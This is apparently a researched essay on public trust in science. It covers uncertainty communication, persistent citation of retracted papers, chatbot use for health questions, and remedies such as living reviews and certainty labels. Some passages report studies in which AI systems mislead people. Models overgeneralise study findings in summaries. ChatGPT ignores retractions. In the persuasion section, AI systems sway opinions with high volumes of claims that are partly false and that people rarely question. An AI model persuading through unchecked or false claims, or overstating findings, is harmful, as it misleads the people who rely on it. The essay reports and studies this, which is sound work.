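Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers saw a figure alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that it was uncertain. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. Readers can see from a range how wrong the figure might be, but have to guess when they are only told "there is some uncertainty".

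*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports less reassuring results from five experiments on more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising the uncertainty of COVID-19 projections reduced trust in some contexts. Playing it down raised support at first, but news that the projections had been revised could cancel that gain or even leave trust lower. An agency therefore has more to gain from stating uncertainty early if it expects its findings to change.

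Learning about failed replications also reduces trust. In *The replicability crisis and public trust in psychological science*, Anvari and Lakens (2018) studied 1,129 people, mostly Europeans. Those told that many psychology findings had failed to replicate trusted past research less than a control group did. Another group, told about both the failures and planned reforms, trusted future research less than the control group did, although the reforms were meant to reassure. In *No Replication, No Trust?*, Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020) tried to repair trust by explaining the failures, describing greater openness and reporting that replication rates had recovered. They could not show that any of these worked, but their samples may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

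*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) reports a survey of 4,786 American adults about researchers whose results had or had not replicated. Respondents cared more about how a researcher pursued the question and responded to new evidence than about whether the first result was true. A scientist who openly corrects a mistake can therefore gain a better reputation even if the field's reputation suffers.

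These experiments mostly measured reactions to a single message within minutes. If AI speeds up research, people may hear of dozens of reversals a year on subjects from diet to medicine. The Pew series is perhaps the closest evidence on how people respond to repeated reversals, but politics changed over the same period, so nobody can separate the effect of the reversals from the effect of politics.

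### How long retracted claims last

A correction often reaches fewer people than the original claim. Budd, Sievert and Schultz (1998), in *Phenomena of Retraction*, counted 2,034 citations of 235 medical papers after journals had retracted them. Of the 299 citations they examined, only 19 mentioned the retraction.

Digital publishing has not stopped researchers from citing retracted studies. In 2008 a journal retracted a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung patients because of falsified data. Jodi Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) found in *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report* that researchers were still citing the trial 11 years later. Of the 112 later citations whose wording they could check, 107 did not mention the retraction.

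News coverage fades faster, but usually before the retraction comes. In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (2022), Peng, Romero and Horvát tracked online attention to 3,851 retracted papers. After publication, these papers received more attention from news outlets and social media than similar papers that were never retracted. By the time of the retraction, people were discussing the scandal more than the findings, so most readers of the original story had probably moved on. The ivermectin trial, withdrawn after eight months, followed the same course.

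Chatbots can also spread retracted claims. For *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted or seriously questioned papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. When the researchers asked whether claims from such papers were true, ChatGPT answered positively about two thirds of the time. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A current chatbot that searches the web would have a better chance of finding a retraction notice.

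### Asking a chatbot

According to Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026), 49% of American adults ever use chatbots. The share is 66% among adults under 30 and 23% among those 65 or over. Among people who never use them, 45% say distrust of chatbots' accuracy is a major reason.

Many people ask AI chatbots about health. In a 2024 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 17% of adults said they did so at least once a month. That share has probably grown, since ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports that more people are asking chatbots about their own health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that some users want to diagnose themselves, others want to understand laboratory results, and nearly all find the information helpful.

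By contrast, only 8% of adults were using chatbots for information on the 2026 midterms, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). But 71% of that group used them to check claims they had come across elsewhere. People who do the same with science news are using a chatbot to judge whether claims are true.

Americans want more supervision when a doctor's office uses AI. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 60% said they were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment (Pew Research Center, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026).

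| Task | Open to AI alone | Open to AI with a final human review | Not open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Explaining laboratory results | 8% | 53% | 31% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |

The public is therefore asking for the scarcest resource, an expert's time. A person who asks a chatbot at home to explain a lab result gets an arrangement that only 8% of adults accept in a clinic.

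### Summaries that claim too much

A chatbot can mislead readers by making a study's findings sound more general than they are. If 40 patients in a trial had less pain after taking a drug, "the drug reduced pain in these patients" is accurate, while "the drug reduces pain" implies that it works for everyone. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to look for such shifts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking the models for accuracy did not fix this, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

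The odds of containing a broad generalisation were also 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for human-written ones. Odds ratios overstate the difference in rates when the event is common. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, for example, 35% of the AI ones would, or three and a half times as many. That is still a large gap, but the models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

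Stating a result too broadly makes reversals look worse than they are. Readers who learned only that a drug "reduces pain" will see a later trial that finds no effect in older patients as a contradiction. They may not if they know that the first result came from 40 younger patients.

### AI that sets out to persuade

Some people will use AI to change minds about science. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others, measured how well AI can change people's minds. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again.

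Compared with a neutral chat, AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, while champion debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance shifted them by 8.3. Eight hours of coaching against the AI did not significantly raise the debaters' scores. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7.

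AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were hardly more likely to suspect dishonesty when more of the claims were false. At two minutes per claim, checking all 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation would take over an hour.

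When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation is therefore a limited threat. But people who consult the same chatbot every week would hear its claims again before the effect had faded, and the company that trains the chatbot decides what it argues for. The study covered policies, on which people may change their minds more easily than on vaccines or evolution, and its participants were paid.

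### Ways to help people keep up

In a living review, researchers search for new studies at short intervals and revise the conclusions when necessary, to keep advice from going out of date. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) examined 100 reviews and found that 23% needed updating within two years and 7% were out of date on the day they appeared. During the pandemic, an Australian taskforce updated its treatment guidelines weekly. This is good evidence that experts need living reviews, but little evidence of whether ordinary people read them. The public probably benefits mainly through doctors.

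Plain labels of certainty change how much people trust evidence, though the agencies that use them may not welcome the effect. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (2021), Claudia Schneider, Freeman and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection against COVID-19. People who saw the evidence labelled "low" quality trusted it less than those who saw no label, by a quarter of a standard deviation, so about 60% of the unlabelled group trusted it more than the average person in the labelled group did. A "high" label made no significant difference, which suggests that people assume evidence is strong unless told otherwise. Labels are therefore most useful on weak findings, and a large volume of unchecked AI results would include many of those.

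Citizens' panels give a small group time to question experts. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a weekend in 2019 when about 500 American voters discussed policy with balanced briefing materials. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the proposals that had divided them most. But only about one American adult in 500,000 took part, and everybody else has to trust the panel's conclusions. Panels are better suited to advising on how much risk to accept than to teaching the public. They could also improve scientists' reputation for being open to other people's views, which was the weakest part of their reputation in the 68-country survey.

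AI tutors reach far more people, and some of the evidence for them is strong. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their evidence with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. A fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the AI's claims as true. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 194 Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in class, but course staff had given the tutor worked solutions. In both studies the researchers instructed the model and chose the task. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the same ability to supply many facts quickly made AI persuasive on any side, and accuracy varied widely between models.

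Living reviews and labels would work well together, because a tutor or chatbot could draw on a current review and repeat its label. It could still overgeneralise, but its makers can test for this by comparing its answers with the reviews.

### What people need to follow

Nobody can follow every new result. Reading about one family of results a day from OpenAI's October mathematics release would take just over a year, and most of those results would not affect what the reader does. People can leave the correctness of a proof, the choice of statistical method or the outcome of a single early experiment to specialists, and wait for a review that combines the findings of several studies.

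People have more reason to follow scientific findings that affect their own choices, such as a new risk from a drug they take. For these findings, they need to know what the advice is, how certain it is and whether it has changed recently. It also helps to know that the effects reported in early studies often shrink when other researchers repeat the work. With this information, patients can ask a doctor useful questions without reading the study.

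People do not need technical knowledge to choose research priorities. Cologna and colleagues asked people what scientists should work on. Respondents gave public health the highest priority and defence technology the lowest, and they thought scientists were neglecting poverty. An expert body has no special authority to overrule the public on these priorities, though it can explain what people would give up with each choice.

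Any body that people rely on in this way should publish its reasons, its funding and its past mistakes, and someone other than the company behind a result should judge it. Independent judgment matters more for AI results than for most, because companies often announce them and business leaders rank near the bottom in Pew's surveys. Worldwide, about a third of people trust scientists a lot, compared with 26% for governments and 17% for journalists. Local experience seems to affect trust too. Among people with a lot of confidence in their country's hospitals and clinics, 43% trust science a lot, compared with 26% overall. The survey cannot show whether confidence in clinics leads to trust in science or the reverse, but a clinic is where many people find out whether scientific advice works for them.
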